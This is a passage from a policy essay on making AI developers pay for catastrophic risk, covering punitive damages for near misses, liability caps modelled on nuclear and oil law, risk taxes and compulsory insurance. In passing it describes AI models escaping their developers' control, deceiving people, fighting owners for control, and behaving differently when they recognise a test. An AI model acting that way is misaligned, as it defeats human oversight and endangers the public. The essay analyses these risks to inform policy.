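To apply it to the worked example, suppose the developer also risks near misses that cost $1 billion each. The chance of one is 2% a year without the safeguard and 1% with it. A catastrophe would do $400 billion more harm than the developer could pay for, so N is 0.2% × $400 billion = $800 million a year. Without the safeguard, a near miss happens on average in one year in 50, so the punitive damages for each must be $800 million / 2% = $40 billion, forty times the compensation. The table shows what the developer can expect to pay each year.

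| Expected yearly cost to the developer | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation after near misses | $20 million | $10 million |
| Punitive damages after near misses | $800 million | $400 million |
| Loss of its assets in a catastrophe | $200 million | $100 million |
| Total | $1,020 million | $510 million |

Each total equals the harm the developer can expect to cause, including the part it could not pay for after a catastrophe. The safeguard now saves the developer $510 million a year, so it is well worth the $200 million.

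The proposal also works on much poorer companies than ordinary strict liability does. A developer with $20 billion couldn't pay $40 billion, but it would lose everything in a near miss, which is ten times as likely as a catastrophe. A developer would buy the safeguard if it had more than about $18 billion to lose, compared with $200 billion under strict liability alone.

This calculation works only if CT is the harm that the developer could expect in advance. Weil defines it that way, but then suggests that a court could add up the harm the system actually did. In the worked example, that would cut the punitive damages from $40 billion to $800 million. The developer would then expect to pay only $16 million a year in punitive damages, and would leave out the safeguard. In the drug trial, too, punitive damages of $2 billion are enough only if the developer could be sure that such a near miss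 would happen. If the chance was 2%, they should be $100 billion.

### Which near misses should cost most

The last part of the formula, EP / EA, puts more of the charge on near misses that share a cause with the catastrophe. If precautions that halve a victim's expected harm also halve the risk of catastrophe, EP is 1. If they reduce that risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2.

Suppose half of the developer's expected near-miss harm comes from models that escape its control, with an EP of 1, and half from bad medical advice, with an EP of 0.2. The average EP is 0.6. Punitive damages would be about $67 billion after an escape that caused $1 billion of harm, and about $13 billion after medical advice that caused the same amount. The developer would still expect to pay $800 million a year in total, but would gain most from preventing escapes.

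Weil considers this weight important because liability might otherwise lead companies to eliminate the warning signs without reducing the danger much. Suppose a filter reduced the chance of a near miss from 2% to 0.5% a year but left the chance of a catastrophe at 0.2%. The formula would raise the punitive damages for each near miss to $160 billion, so the filter would not reduce the developer's expected punitive damages. But the developer can pay only $100 billion, so its expected payments after near misses would fall from $820 million a year to $500 million, even though the risk of catastrophe had not changed.

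### Constitutional limits on punitive damages

An American court could not easily award forty times the compensation. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court overturned a punitive award of $145 million on top of $1 million in compensation, according to Liability Risk and Insurance's *Punitive damage cut in relation to compensation*. The Court said that punitive damages of more than nine times the compensation would rarely satisfy due process, and that punitive damages equal to the compensation might be the limit if the compensation was already substantial.

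If punitive damages were nine times the compensation, the developer would pay $9 billion in them after a near miss. The safeguard would then save the developer $200 million a year, exactly what it costs. If punitive damages only equalled the compensation, the safeguard would save $120 million a year and the developer would leave it out. The limit weakens the incentive more when a near miss leads to little compensation. In the drug trial, nine times the compensation is $90 million, less than a twentieth of what Weil's calculation requires.

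The Court also restricts what punitive damages can punish. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it set aside $79.5 million awarded to a smoker's widow because the award in effect punished the company for injuries to people outside the case (PropertyCasualty360, 2007). Jurors may still consider harm to others when they judge how badly a company behaved. Fortune (2007) called the 5–4 ruling narrow and confusing, and noted that it did little to strengthen the nine-times guideline. The Oregon courts later upheld the award, which was nearly 100 times the compensation, on another ground, and it stood.

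The rule about other people's injuries is probably a bigger obstacle to Weil's proposal than the ratio, because almost everyone at risk in a catastrophe would not be a party to the case. Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* acknowledges that there is no precedent for calculating punitive damages from harm that never happened. The closest case may be *TXO Production v. Alliance Resources* (1993), in which the Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on top of $19,000 in compensation, partly because the scheme could have cost Alliance millions. But TXO had acted in bad faith, and Alliance, the potential victim, was a party to the case.

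Courts also compare punitive damages with the civil fines for similar conduct. A $40 billion punitive award would look absurd beside California's maximum fine of $1 million for a first breach of its AI safety law, so low fines may weaken liability too.

Existing law usually allows punitive damages only if the defendant acted with malice or recklessness. Weil would drop this requirement, because even a careful company can create a risk of harm that it couldn't pay for. In Daniel Filan's interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil admits that judges are unlikely to agree. Polinsky and Shavell had already urged courts to base punitive damages on a wrongdoer's chance of escaping liability, but they didn't. Legislators could change the rule, but Weil says that when they reform accident law they almost always limit liability. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*,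 adds that such a major change would affect every kind of accident case.

Weil hopes that a statute warning developers in advance would address much of the Supreme Court's concern about fairness. That might not be enough, because a warning doesn't make future victims part of the case. A simpler solution would be a civil fine that the state collects after a near miss. The state can act for everyone at risk, and the people hurt in the near miss would have no claim to a windfall of forty times their losses. But the Constitution also forbids excessive fines, so a $40 billion fine would still face a challenge.

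### Catastrophes without a near miss

Weil accepts that his proposal for punitive damages fails if the first serious accident is the catastrophe, because nobody would ever pay the damages. Trout thinks suitable near misses may be hard to find, while Weil expects many dangerous systems to reveal themselves early, because they have narrow goals or try to take control before they can succeed.

The proposal can work even if no near misses happen, as long as developers expect them and take precautions. But near misses must be considerably more likely than the catastrophe, or the punitive damages will again exceed what the developer can pay. In the worked example, the developer can pay the full amount only if the yearly chance of a near miss is at least 0.8%, four times the chance of a catastrophe.

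The most capable systems may be the least likely to give warning, because a system that can tell when it would fail might wait until it could succeed. Near misses may also cause no harm for which a court could award damages. For example, most of the losses of control alleged in Bonta's complaint against OpenAI may have had no outside victim who could sue. A regulator could still fine the developer for missing safeguards in each case.

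Punitive damages this large would also discourage developers from looking for problems. Ramakrishnan points out that when a company tests its product, it creates evidence victims can use to show what caused their injuries and what the company knew. He thinks strict liability makes this worse, because a company gets less credit for being careful. It could even encourage companies to release models for anyone to download, since victims of a cyberattack would then find it harder to prove which model the attacker used.

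Disclosing a near miss would also be very expensive, because the developer would be certain to lose $41 billion. By the earlier calculation for incident reports, if the developer had a 75% chance of hiding the near miss, the fine for hiding it would have to be at least $123 billion, more than the developer has. And if victims successfully sued over only half of all near misses, the punitive damages in each successful case would have to double to $80 billion.

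Weil lists other gaps in *The limits of liability* (2024). A judgment may be worthless against a foreign developer with few assets in the country where people were hurt. Governments are often immune from lawsuits, and even when they aren't, officials respond more to political pressure than to damages.

### What a jury would have to estimate

Weil answers doubts about estimating tiny probabilities by arguing that every safety policy depends on some estimate of the risk. A jury at least decides after a system has failed in a particular way, so it knows more than a regulator did before the release.

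This is only partly convincing. To justify the safeguard in the worked example, a legislature only has to know that the benefit exceeds $200 million a year, whereas a jury has to quantify the whole risk. If the jury underestimated the chance of a catastrophe tenfold, it would award $4 billion in punitive damages instead of $40 billion. A developer that expected this would leave the safeguard out, because it would save only $150 million a year by spending $200 million.

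Large errors in estimating a small probability don't cancel out, which is a problem for Weil's claim to Filan that juries needn't be accurate as long as their errors aren't biased in one direction. Suppose the right award is $40 billion. If half of juries estimated the probability ten times too low and half ten times too high, they would award $4 billion and $400 billion. The average is $202 billion, about five times the right amount, and no developer could pay the larger award.

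Knowing about the failure can also mislead a jury. N should be the risk that a reasonable person would have seen when the developer released the model. The near miss is evidence of what the developer should have noticed, but it doesn't show that the developer should have expected this particular failure. Jurors who have spent weeks hearing about the failure may find it hard to keep that distinction in mind.

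Courts would also need to put a value on the harm. In nearly every American state, damages for wrongful death leave out what life was worth to the person who died. Weil notes that, applied literally, this rule would set the damages for a quick and painless human extinction at zero. He proposes that courts count the value of life itself, as government economists do.

Trout expects courts' estimates to be improvised and inconsistent, and thinks developers might respond by hiring better lawyers instead of making safer models. His concern seems reasonable, because a legal team that cut the developer's punitive damages by a quarter on average would save it $200 million a year, exactly what the safeguard costs.

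### Hanson's formula and private bounties

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a way to give juries less discretion. Hanson's *Foom Liability* is about the danger that an AI system rapidly improves itself, escapes its owners' control and kills everyone. For every scenario this extreme, he expects many near misses in which the system tries and fails. He would make owners strictly liable for these, require them to carry insurance, and set the damages by a formula:

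D = (M + H) × F^N

H is the harm to the victims. M and F are numbers that lawmakers choose in advance, with M above 0 and F above 1. N has a different meaning here than in Weil's formula. It counts how many of eight conditions contributed to the harm:

- the system was improving itself;
- it acted as an agent;
- it could do a wide range of tasks;
- it deceived people intentionally;
- its owner monitored it negligently;
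- its values changed greatly;
- it fought its owner for control of itself; or
- it stole other people's property.

If M is $100 million and F is 2, a near miss that causes $1 billion in harm and meets five of these conditions costs the developer $35 billion, close to the $41 billion it would pay in total under Weil's proposal. M makes a serious near miss expensive even if it hurt hardly anyone. Developers pay nothing if there are no near misses, so Hanson thinks the policy would cost little if the danger turned out to be small.

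The formula means juries don't have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, but they could still disagree about which of its conditions were met. In the Hugging Face hack, the models clearly acted as agents and could do a wide range of tasks. It is debatable whether they intentionally deceived anyone, fought OpenAI for control or stole property, and whether OpenAI monitored them negligently. A court could count anywhere from two to six conditions. If the harm was $10 million, the damages would be $440 million with two conditions and $7 billion with six.

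Weil objects that many of the conditions are matters of degree, that there is no good reason to weight them equally, and that the total is only loosely related to the danger. He would still welcome a simple formula if it approximated the risk well enough. Lawmakers could improve Hanson's formula by giving more weight to deception and resistance to control than to a wide range of abilities, which most frontier models have.

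Hanson has also proposed fine-insured bounties, in which private bounty hunters prove violations and collect the fines. Extinction Bounties, a website that applies the idea to AI, explains that the fine would be based on harm. At $10 million a life, a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8.2 billion people has an expected harm of $82 billion. If the chance of detection is 25%, the expected harm is divided by 0.25, which makes the fine $328 billion.

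Extinction Bounties concludes that such fines are far too large to impose and also unnecessary. People who can build dangerous AI have plenty of other career options, so the threat of a $1 million daily fine should be enough to deter them. This is the reasoning behind a gain-based fine. The fine would have to be larger for a company. The developer in the worked example takes in about $137 million a day, so it could easily pay $1 million a day to continue a profitable but forbidden project.

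Bounties would mainly help with detection, since an employee who knew about a missing safeguard could become very rich by proving it. If bounties raised the probability of detection from 25% to 50%, the smallest fine that deters would fall from $800 million to $400 million. But a bounty hunter might wait to report a violation while daily fines built up, or fabricate evidence. Bounty hunters also need a clearly defined violation to prove, so good rules would still be necessary.

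### A tax on estimated risk

A government can tax risk without waiting for an accident or a breach. In the worked example, it could charge the developer for the expected harm the developer couldn't pay for, which is $800 million a year without the safeguard and $400 million with it. Combined with strict liability, the tax would make the safeguard worth $500 million a year to the developer. The tax would work just as well for catastrophes that come without warning, and the government would collect the money while the developer could still pay.

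Weil supports taxes on carbon emissions but doubts that the same approach suits AI. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, but one AI model can be far more dangerous than another of the same size. A tax on computing power would charge a developer the same amount with or without a safeguard, so it would encourage smaller models but not safer ones.

Trout's alternative to Weil's proposal is in effect a tax of this kind. Developers would pay a fee for each large training run, based on risk estimates from a regular survey of experts. This would lead to fewer lawsuits than punitive damages, and the cost would be more predictable. Weil objects that a government able to measure the risk that well could simply decide which models to allow. But he concedes that a tax might still be useful if a model's benefits were uncertain, because developers could weigh the benefits against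 the tax themselves.

### Whether risk assessments can supply the numbers

The next table compares what each tool would charge in the worked example and what someone has to measure.

| Tool | Charge | What someone has to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Gain-based fine for the breach | $800 million when caught | The developer's saving and the chance of detection |
| Weil's punitive damages | $40 billion per near miss | The size and chance of a catastrophe, the chance of a near miss, and how far the same precautions reduce both |
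| Hanson's liability formula | $35 billion per near miss with five conditions | The harm done and the number of conditions |
| Fine-insured bounty | $2 billion per proven violation | The expected harm of the violation and the chance of detection |
| Tax on estimated risk | $800 million a year, or $400 million with the safeguard | The size and chance of a catastrophe for each model |

Weil suggests that evaluators could estimate the chance of a catastrophe by examining the ways it might happen. For each way, they would multiply the probability that the model is capable of causing the catastrophe by the probability that a capable model would do so. If these were 10% and 2%, the chance of a catastrophe happening that way would be 0.2%. Adding up the chances gives a minimum, because evaluators will not think of every way a catastrophe could happen. If both estimates were three times too low,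 their product would be nine times too low.

Tests are better at showing what a model can do than how often it would do it. If a test of 1,500 independent cases finds no failures, the failure rate is below 0.2% with 95% confidence. But nobody can observe 1,500 independent years of a model in use, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. In 2024, Weil told Filan that he didn't think the technical work was advanced enough to give juries a formula with numbers they could easily estimate. Companies' published ratings don't give probabilities either, only broad risk levels.

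Even the chance of a near miss would be hard to estimate from experience. Ten developers would together have about four near misses in 20 years if each had a 2% chance per year, and about two if each had a 1% chance. A difference that small could easily be luck, yet the punitive damages for each near miss would double if a court believed the yearly chance was 1% instead of 2%.

Smaller incidents are common enough to count. If models escaped control 80 times in testing without a safeguard and 40 times in similar tests with it, that would be good evidence that the safeguard works. It would help a legislature decide whether to require the safeguard, or a court decide whether leaving it out was negligent. But a jury couldn't use it to work out how many of those escapes could have led to a $500 billion catastrophe, and so couldn't determine whether the right award was $4 billion or $40 billion.

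## Caps on liability

A developer can hardly plan for its liability if a court might award $4 billion or $40 billion for the same near miss. A cap would reduce that uncertainty. But once the harm exceeds the cap, the developer has no financial reason to limit further harm.

### What a cap does to incentives

With a cap, a company expects to pay

chance of harm × the smallest of the harm, its assets and the cap.

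The developer in the worked example can pay $100 billion, so under strict liability the safeguard saves it $100 million a year. Under a $16 billion cap, which is about the liability limit for an American nuclear accident, the safeguard saves it only $16 million a year. The smallest additional fine that would deter it from skipping the safeguard rises from $400 million to $736 million.

A cap also weakens the incentive to limit damage. Under the cap, the developer would pay $16 billion with or without the shutdown system described earlier, which cut the harm to $50 billion. The system would therefore be worth nothing to the developer, instead of $50 million a year.

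A developer with only $10 billion would lose everything with or without the cap. The cap therefore helps only the richest developers, which are the ones that liability deters best.

### The case for a cap

One argument for caps is that a useful industry may not form without them. Suppose a model earns its developer $80 million a year and is worth $900 million a year more to users than they pay for it. If the expected harm is $500 million a year, society gains $480 million. But the developer will withdraw the model if it expects to pay $100 million in damages, and keep it if it expects to pay $16 million.

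The same cap would also preserve a model that gave users nothing beyond what they paid for and did $420 million more harm than good. The economist Anthony Heyes, writing in Regulation (2002), accepts that a cap can be justified if it offsets another distortion in the market, but not merely because nobody would invest without it. A direct subsidy would support useful models without weakening the incentive to make them safe.

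Insurers need to know the most they could lose, which supporters give as another reason for a cap. But an insurer can set its own maximum in the policy. It could sell a developer $20 billion of cover and leave the developer liable for the rest. A cap on liability is necessary only if lawmakers want insurance to cover everything the developer might owe.

The best argument for a liability cap is probably that lawmakers can offer it in exchange for strict liability and guaranteed cover. Under a $16 billion cap, victims of a $10 billion accident would then receive full compensation without proving carelessness. But after a $500 billion catastrophe, victims would get about 3 cents for each dollar of harm, instead of the up to 20 cents they could recover without a cap from a developer with $100 billion.

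### The nuclear bargain

Congress made this exchange for nuclear power in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes two layers of cover. The owner of each plant buys $500 million of private insurance, the most available. If an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess, up to $158 million per reactor plus a 5% surcharge:

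$500 million + 95 × $165.9 million ≈ $16.3 billion.

The owners pay this second layer only after an accident, and the law caps their payments at $24.7 million per reactor per year. At that rate, paying the full $158 million would take more than six years. To pay victims sooner, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, can ask Congress for the money or borrow it from the Treasury, and the owners repay it with interest.

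The total cap increases with the number of reactors in the scheme, which has little to do with how much damage one accident could do. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service puts the liability limit for a similar American accident involving three reactors at $47.8 billion.

The plant's owner bears all the liability to the public, so victims don't have to work out whether the operator or a supplier was at fault. After a sufficiently severe release of radiation, the owner also gives up most of its legal defences. The threshold is so high that the regulator decided the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania did not reach it.

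Insurers still paid quickly after that accident. They advanced living expenses to families who had left the area, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. Claims and legal costs came to about $71 million, roughly half of the private insurance then available. No American accident has yet required money from the second layer.

If damage exceeds the cap, the law commits Congress to review the accident and take whatever action it considers necessary for "full and prompt compensation". *42 U.S.C. § 2210* (OpenJurist) requires the president to propose compensation plans and ways to fund them, and allows Congress to tax reactor owners afterwards. But the law sets no money aside, and a future Congress could decide that less compensation was necessary. The Supreme Court relied partly on this commitment when it upheld the cap in *Duke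 Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978). It considered the scheme a fair substitute for the right to sue without a cap.

Lawmakers expected the Price-Anderson Act to last ten years, while the nuclear industry established itself. In 2024 Congress extended the authority to cover new reactors through 2065, 108 years after the act began. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026) notes that people still consider this protection crucial for building new reactors. If so, a temporary cap for AI developers could also be hard to remove, especially once investors had planned around it.

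### How much the nuclear cap is worth

A cap is a subsidy even if no accident ever happens, because the owner doesn't have to buy insurance for losses above the cap. Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, estimated the subsidy to nuclear reactors from the premiums for the first $160 million of insurance and the regulator's estimate of the probability of a worst-case accident. They fitted a curve for the probability of losses of every size, then used it to estimate the expected losses above the cap. They put the subsidy at $60 million per reactor per year before 1982, when the cap was $560 million, and $22 million after Congress raised the cap to about $7 billion in 1988.

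In *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998) found that Dubin and Rothwell had misread the insurance contracts and overestimated the subsidy by a factor of four to ten. Correcting this would reduce the subsidy for the later period to between $2.2 million and $5.5 million per reactor. For 100 reactors, the annual subsidy would be $2.2 billion by Dubin and Rothwell's estimate, or between $220 million and $550 million by Heyes and Liston-Heyes's.

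Heyes later warned in *Regulation* against trusting either result. The method assumes that the insurer knows the true risk and has set the premium accordingly, but he thought nobody knew it. The highest value he considered possible for the subsidy was 60 times the lowest. An estimate for AI would be even less reliable, because insurers have much less experience with AI accidents and no agreed probability for the worst one.

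### The Deepwater Horizon spill

The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 combines a much lower cap with broad exceptions. In April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and started a huge oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. The act made BP, which operated the well, strictly liable for the spill. BP had to pay all the clean-up costs, but the act capped its liability for other damage, such as lost fishing income, at $75 million, which was less than BP had earned every two days in 2009.

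The cap did not apply if gross negligence, wilful misconduct or the breach of a federal safety rule caused the spill, or if the company failed to report the spill or refused to help clean it up. Above the cap, victims could claim from a fund financed by a tax on oil. At the time, the fund could pay up to $1 billion per spill. The act also left states free to impose further liability, and the cap did not cover fines.

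BP promised not to use the cap and set up a $20 billion compensation fund within two months. In 2014 a federal judge found BP grossly negligent, so it would have lost the cap anyway. BP later settled the main government claims for $20.8 billion, including a $5.5 billion civil fine. By early 2018 BP estimated the total cost of the disaster at about $65 billion, including the clean-up and criminal penalties.

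BP could afford to pay, and it still wanted the government's permission to drill in the Gulf. The case shows that a cap may not hold after a disaster if the company has broken rules and depends on the government's goodwill. It doesn't show that a cap is harmless when a company is rich, because BP's managers may have expected the cap to hold before the explosion. That expectation could have weakened their incentive to take care, even though the cap saved BP nothing later.

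After the spill, some senators tried to raise the cap to $10 billion. Opponents argued that only the largest oil companies could then drill offshore, and the proposal failed. Inflation adjustments have since raised the cap to only about $168 million. The cap serves the public poorly, because a company rich enough to pay billions gets the same protection as a small one.

### A capped scheme for AI

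*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes adapting the nuclear scheme to frontier AI. The adapted scheme would apply to "critical AI occurrences", events that caused a catastrophic loss or easily could have. Lawmakers might define these by the size of the loss, how the system failed, or whether a dangerous weapon or critical infrastructure was involved.

The developer would be strictly liable for these events and would lose most defences based on its own care or the victim's conduct, though it could still argue that a victim had wrongfully caused the harm or failed to limit it. Nobody else would be liable, so insurers would not face claims against several policyholders for one accident. The developer would have to carry insurance, and its liability would be capped.

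In response to the objection about incentives, Trout argues that bankruptcy already limits what a developer can pay. Lawmakers could therefore set the cap well above a developer's assets without reducing deterrence. In the worked example, a cap of $100 billion or more would not reduce deterrence, but a cap of $16 billion would.

Trout doubts that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers more careful, and expects it mainly to reduce how much AI they develop. Whether he is right depends on what safeguards cost. A developer that could pay the full $200 billion would just break even on the $200 million safeguard. If a safeguard with the same effect cost $400 million, it would still be a good investment for society, since it would prevent $500 million of expected harm, but the developer would buy it only if it had more than $400 billion to lose. Trout's premise that such investments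 are rare may be right, but it needs evidence from actual AI safeguards.

Making only the developer liable is simpler for victims, but it could make other companies careless. For example, a hospital that can't be liable has less reason to heed a developer's warning against connecting a model to its equipment. Trout cites research suggesting that users can do less to prevent harm as models become more autonomous. Even so, lawmakers could let the developer recover money from a company that ignored clear instructions, without making victims sue both.

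In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) recommend a federal certificate that would link a liability cap to documented safety practices. They think this would encourage developers to adopt higher standards voluntarily. The nuclear scheme is a weaker precedent for a voluntary scheme than they suggest, because reactor owners must arrange cover as a condition of their licences. Still, a cap could be a substantial reward. In the worked example, a $16 billion cap would reduce expected damages for a developer with the safeguard by $84 million a year.

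### Bills to shield developers

Some recent American bills would remove liability altogether instead of limiting it. One is the RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025 (U.S. Congress, *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, 2025). It covers errors that AI products make when doctors, lawyers and other licensed professionals use them to serve clients. A developer would be immune if it published technical details about the product and the instructions that shape its behaviour, and warned professionals about its limitations. It would lose this protection if it acted recklessly or if harm resulted from its failure to update the documents within 30 days of discovering a serious new fault.

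Senator Cynthia Lummis argued that this was not "blanket immunity" because professionals would still be responsible for checking the product's output, according to her office's *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025). Relying on professionals is reasonable if a doctor can easily spot the mistake, but it works less well for a subtle error that affects thousands of patients, since each doctor would face only a few claims and the developer would pay for none of them. FYI's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (2025) lists no co-sponsors and no action after the bill's introduction. The bill will lapse in January 2027 if Congress does not pass it.

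The Illinois General Assembly considered protecting developers from liability for much larger harms. SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would have applied when a model caused or materially enabled at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm had to involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or autonomous conduct that would be a crime if a human did it. To qualify, a developer would have had to publish a safety protocol and a report on the model, follow the protocol before releasing the model, and not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly.

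This shield would have created a stranger incentive than a cap. A careless developer could owe $900 million for an accident that caused $900 million in damage, but nothing for one that caused $1.1 billion. A shutdown system that reduced the damage from $1.1 billion to $900 million would therefore add $900 million to the developer's liability. Under a $1 billion cap, the same system would save the developer $100 million.

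According to *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026), OpenAI backed the bill as a way to reduce serious risks while still making the technology widely available, but Anthropic called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". The law professor Anat Lior told Munis that the law doesn't usually require victims of highly dangerous activities to prove intent or recklessness.

OpenAI changed its position in May 2026. In written testimony to the Illinois Senate, it denied supporting the liability shield and said it had favoured the bill for its common safety standards, according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*. The bill's sponsor had earlier called it "an initiative of OpenAI". The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) records that the bill returned to the Senate's Assignments Committee on 22 May after missing several deadlines. Both companies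 instead endorsed SB 315, which is now law but gives people harmed by AI no right to sue, according to Legal Examiner's *Illinois's New AI Law Won't Let You Sue Over AI Harm*.

Unlike these shields, Anthropic's proposed federal framework would not let compliance create even a presumption against liability. Developers would therefore still have a reason to look for dangers that regulators had missed. In the earlier example of an unusually dangerous model, a developer with $100 billion at stake would buy $50 million of extra monitoring that no rule required. Under a $16 billion cap, that monitoring would save it only $16 million in expected damages, and under full immunity it would save nothing.

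### Europe removes an old cap

The European Union is moving away from caps. Its new Product Liability Directive will apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly covers software, including AI systems, and makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness.

The EU's 1985 product liability directive let countries cap a manufacturer's total liability for deaths and injuries caused by identical products with the same defect, at no less than 70 million European currency units, the forerunner of the euro. Germany set its cap at €85 million. Such a cap would suit AI especially badly, because millions of people can use copies of one model with the same fault. The new directive forbids national laws from capping liability to victims.

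The directive still leaves large gaps for catastrophic harm. Only individuals can claim, and they can't recover purely financial losses. If an AI system shut down a hospital network, an injured patient might have a claim, but the hospital would need another legal basis to recover its lost income. Developers can generally avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although countries may restrict this defence. A proposed AI Liability Directive would have helped with some fault-based claims, but the EU abandoned it in 2025, as Kierans and colleagues note.

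### What a cap should depend on

If lawmakers cap liability for AI harms, they should set the cap at least as high as the developer's assets and insurance combined. The nuclear cap is based on the available insurance, which makes sense if plant owners could pay little beyond it. But if an AI developer has $100 billion in assets and $20 billion of insurance, a $20 billion cap would waste most of the deterrent effect of those assets.

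A lower cap would be less harmful if developers lost its protection when they broke a safety rule, as oil companies do. The table shows the developer's expected yearly payments for a catastrophe under different rules, assuming strict liability and a legal duty to install the safeguard.

| Rule | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard | Yearly value of the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | $200 million | $100 million | $100 million |
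| $16 billion cap in every case | $32 million | $16 million | $16 million |
| Cap lost if the missing safeguard caused the catastrophe | $116 million | $16 million | $100 million |
| Cap lost whenever the safeguard is missing | $200 million | $16 million | $184 million |

A liability cap that depends on compliance can preserve or even strengthen the incentive to install safeguards. Removing the cap for any serious breach gives the strongest incentive, and victims don't have to prove that the breach caused the catastrophe. But a developer shouldn't lose its protection over minor paperwork errors, or the cap would offer little certainty.

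This approach works only if the law requires the right safeguards. Oil companies have to follow detailed federal drilling rules, but California's AI law mostly requires developers to follow plans they wrote themselves. A developer that promised little could keep its cap after a catastrophe that better precautions would have prevented. Removing the cap for gross negligence would cover obvious omissions, but not a failure to take precautions whose value only the developer understood.

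Lawmakers also need to decide who pays above the cap. A promise that Congress will consider the matter later gives victims little security. If the government instead guaranteed full compensation above a $16 billion cap, it would expect to pay $968 million a year for the developer without the safeguard and $484 million with it. It could recover that cost from the developer through a tax on estimated risk like the one described earlier.

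## Compulsory insurance and shared liability

A government that guarantees compensation after an AI catastrophe takes on losses the developer can't pay. Lawmakers could instead require the developer to insure against some of those losses, so that it pays for the risk in yearly premiums while it still has the money.

### Paying for a disaster in advance

Shavell gives the example of someone with $100,000 who has a 1% chance of doing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, they would pay $1,000 on average. If the law makes them buy $500,000 of cover, the premium alone is $5,000. Cutting the risk by a tenth of a percentage point is worth $100 to them without insurance and $500 in lower premiums with it, provided the insurer notices the improvement and adjusts the price.

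The next table applies this to the developer in the worked example, which can pay $100 billion towards a $500 billion catastrophe. It assumes strict liability, insurance that pays out on top of the developer's own assets, and an insurer that checks for the safeguard and charges a premium equal to its expected payout.

| Cover on top of $100 billion in assets | Yearly premium without the safeguard | Yearly premium with the safeguard | Yearly value of the safeguard to the developer |
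|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0 | $100 million |
| $20 billion | $40 million | $20 million | $120 million |
| $100 billion | $200 million | $100 million | $200 million |
| $400 billion | $800 million | $400 million | $500 million |

Cover of $20 billion is too little to make the developer buy a safeguard that costs $200 million a year. The developer breaks even on the safeguard at $100 billion of cover, and bears the whole cost of the risk only at $400 billion. Smaller amounts of cover still reduce the fine a regulator needs to deter the developer. With $20 billion of cover, the minimum fine falls from $400 million to $320 million.

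A mandate matters more for a poorer company. For a developer with $10 billion, $20 billion of cover would triple the value of the safeguard, from $10 million to $30 million a year. The developer would not buy this cover voluntarily, because it would be paying for losses that would otherwise fall on its victims.

Large amounts of cover also reward developers for limiting the damage. The shutdown system that reduced the harm from $500 billion to $150 billion was worth nothing to a developer that would go bankrupt either way. With $400 billion of cover, the same system would save the developer $350 million a year in premiums.

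### When insurance makes companies careless

Insurance can also weaken the incentive to take care, because the insurer pays for the accidents. Economists call this moral hazard. In the earlier example of near misses that cost $1 billion each, the safeguard saves an uninsured developer $10 million a year in compensation. If an insurer pays for near misses and charges the same premium with or without the safeguard, the developer saves nothing by adopting it.

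Shavell also describes a less obvious moral hazard from the premium itself. Someone who has $200,000 and spends $30,000 of it on insurance can lose only $170,000 in an accident that bankrupts them, so they have slightly less reason to avoid one. This hardly matters for rare catastrophes, because a $40 million premium is 0.04% of the developer's assets.

Trout lists several ways insurers can counter moral hazard. They can leave part of each loss with the policyholder, inspect its operations and base the premium on what they find, refuse cover to companies without certain safeguards, and refuse to pay a company that broke the terms. American Nuclear Insurers, which covers US reactors, employs nuclear engineers who regularly inspect the plants, and adjusts each premium to the results.

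According to Trout, Weil would reduce moral hazard by having the insurance pay only after the developer's own assets run out. The developer would then pay for every near miss itself, but a moderately large accident could ruin it before the insurance paid anything.

If the insurer can't observe safeguards at all, a mandate can still affect which models a developer runs. Under strict liability alone, the developer keeps running the model from the earlier example that earns $300 million a year and does $500 million of expected harm even with the safeguard. If it had to buy $400 billion of cover, it would withdraw the model, because the premiums would be $400 million a year, more than the model earns.

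### Insuring against fines and punitive damages

The law bars companies from insuring against criminal fines and some civil penalties. Shavell points out that such a ban can make risk-averse people more careful. The ban also makes sense for the fines in the worked example, because if every developer could insure against an $800 million fine at the same flat premium, none would have a reason to avoid it. The developer in the example can also afford the fine without insurance.

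Many American states let insurers pay punitive damages, but California and New York do not, on the ground that this would spare wrongdoers their punishment. That objection is weaker for the punitive damages Weil proposes, because they don't depend on wrongdoing. A developer with $20 billion can't pay $40 billion in damages after a near miss, but it could pay a premium based on its chance of having one. A state that adopted Weil's proposal would therefore have good reason to allow insurance, at least if insurers could tell careful developers from careless ones.

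### Requiring assets instead

A simpler rule would bar any developer whose assets fall below a set minimum. Shavell proved that if insurers can observe how careful their clients are, the best insurance requirement always does better than the best minimum-asset rule. The insurance requirement admits more of the people whose activity is worth the risk, and it gives them a reason to be careful.

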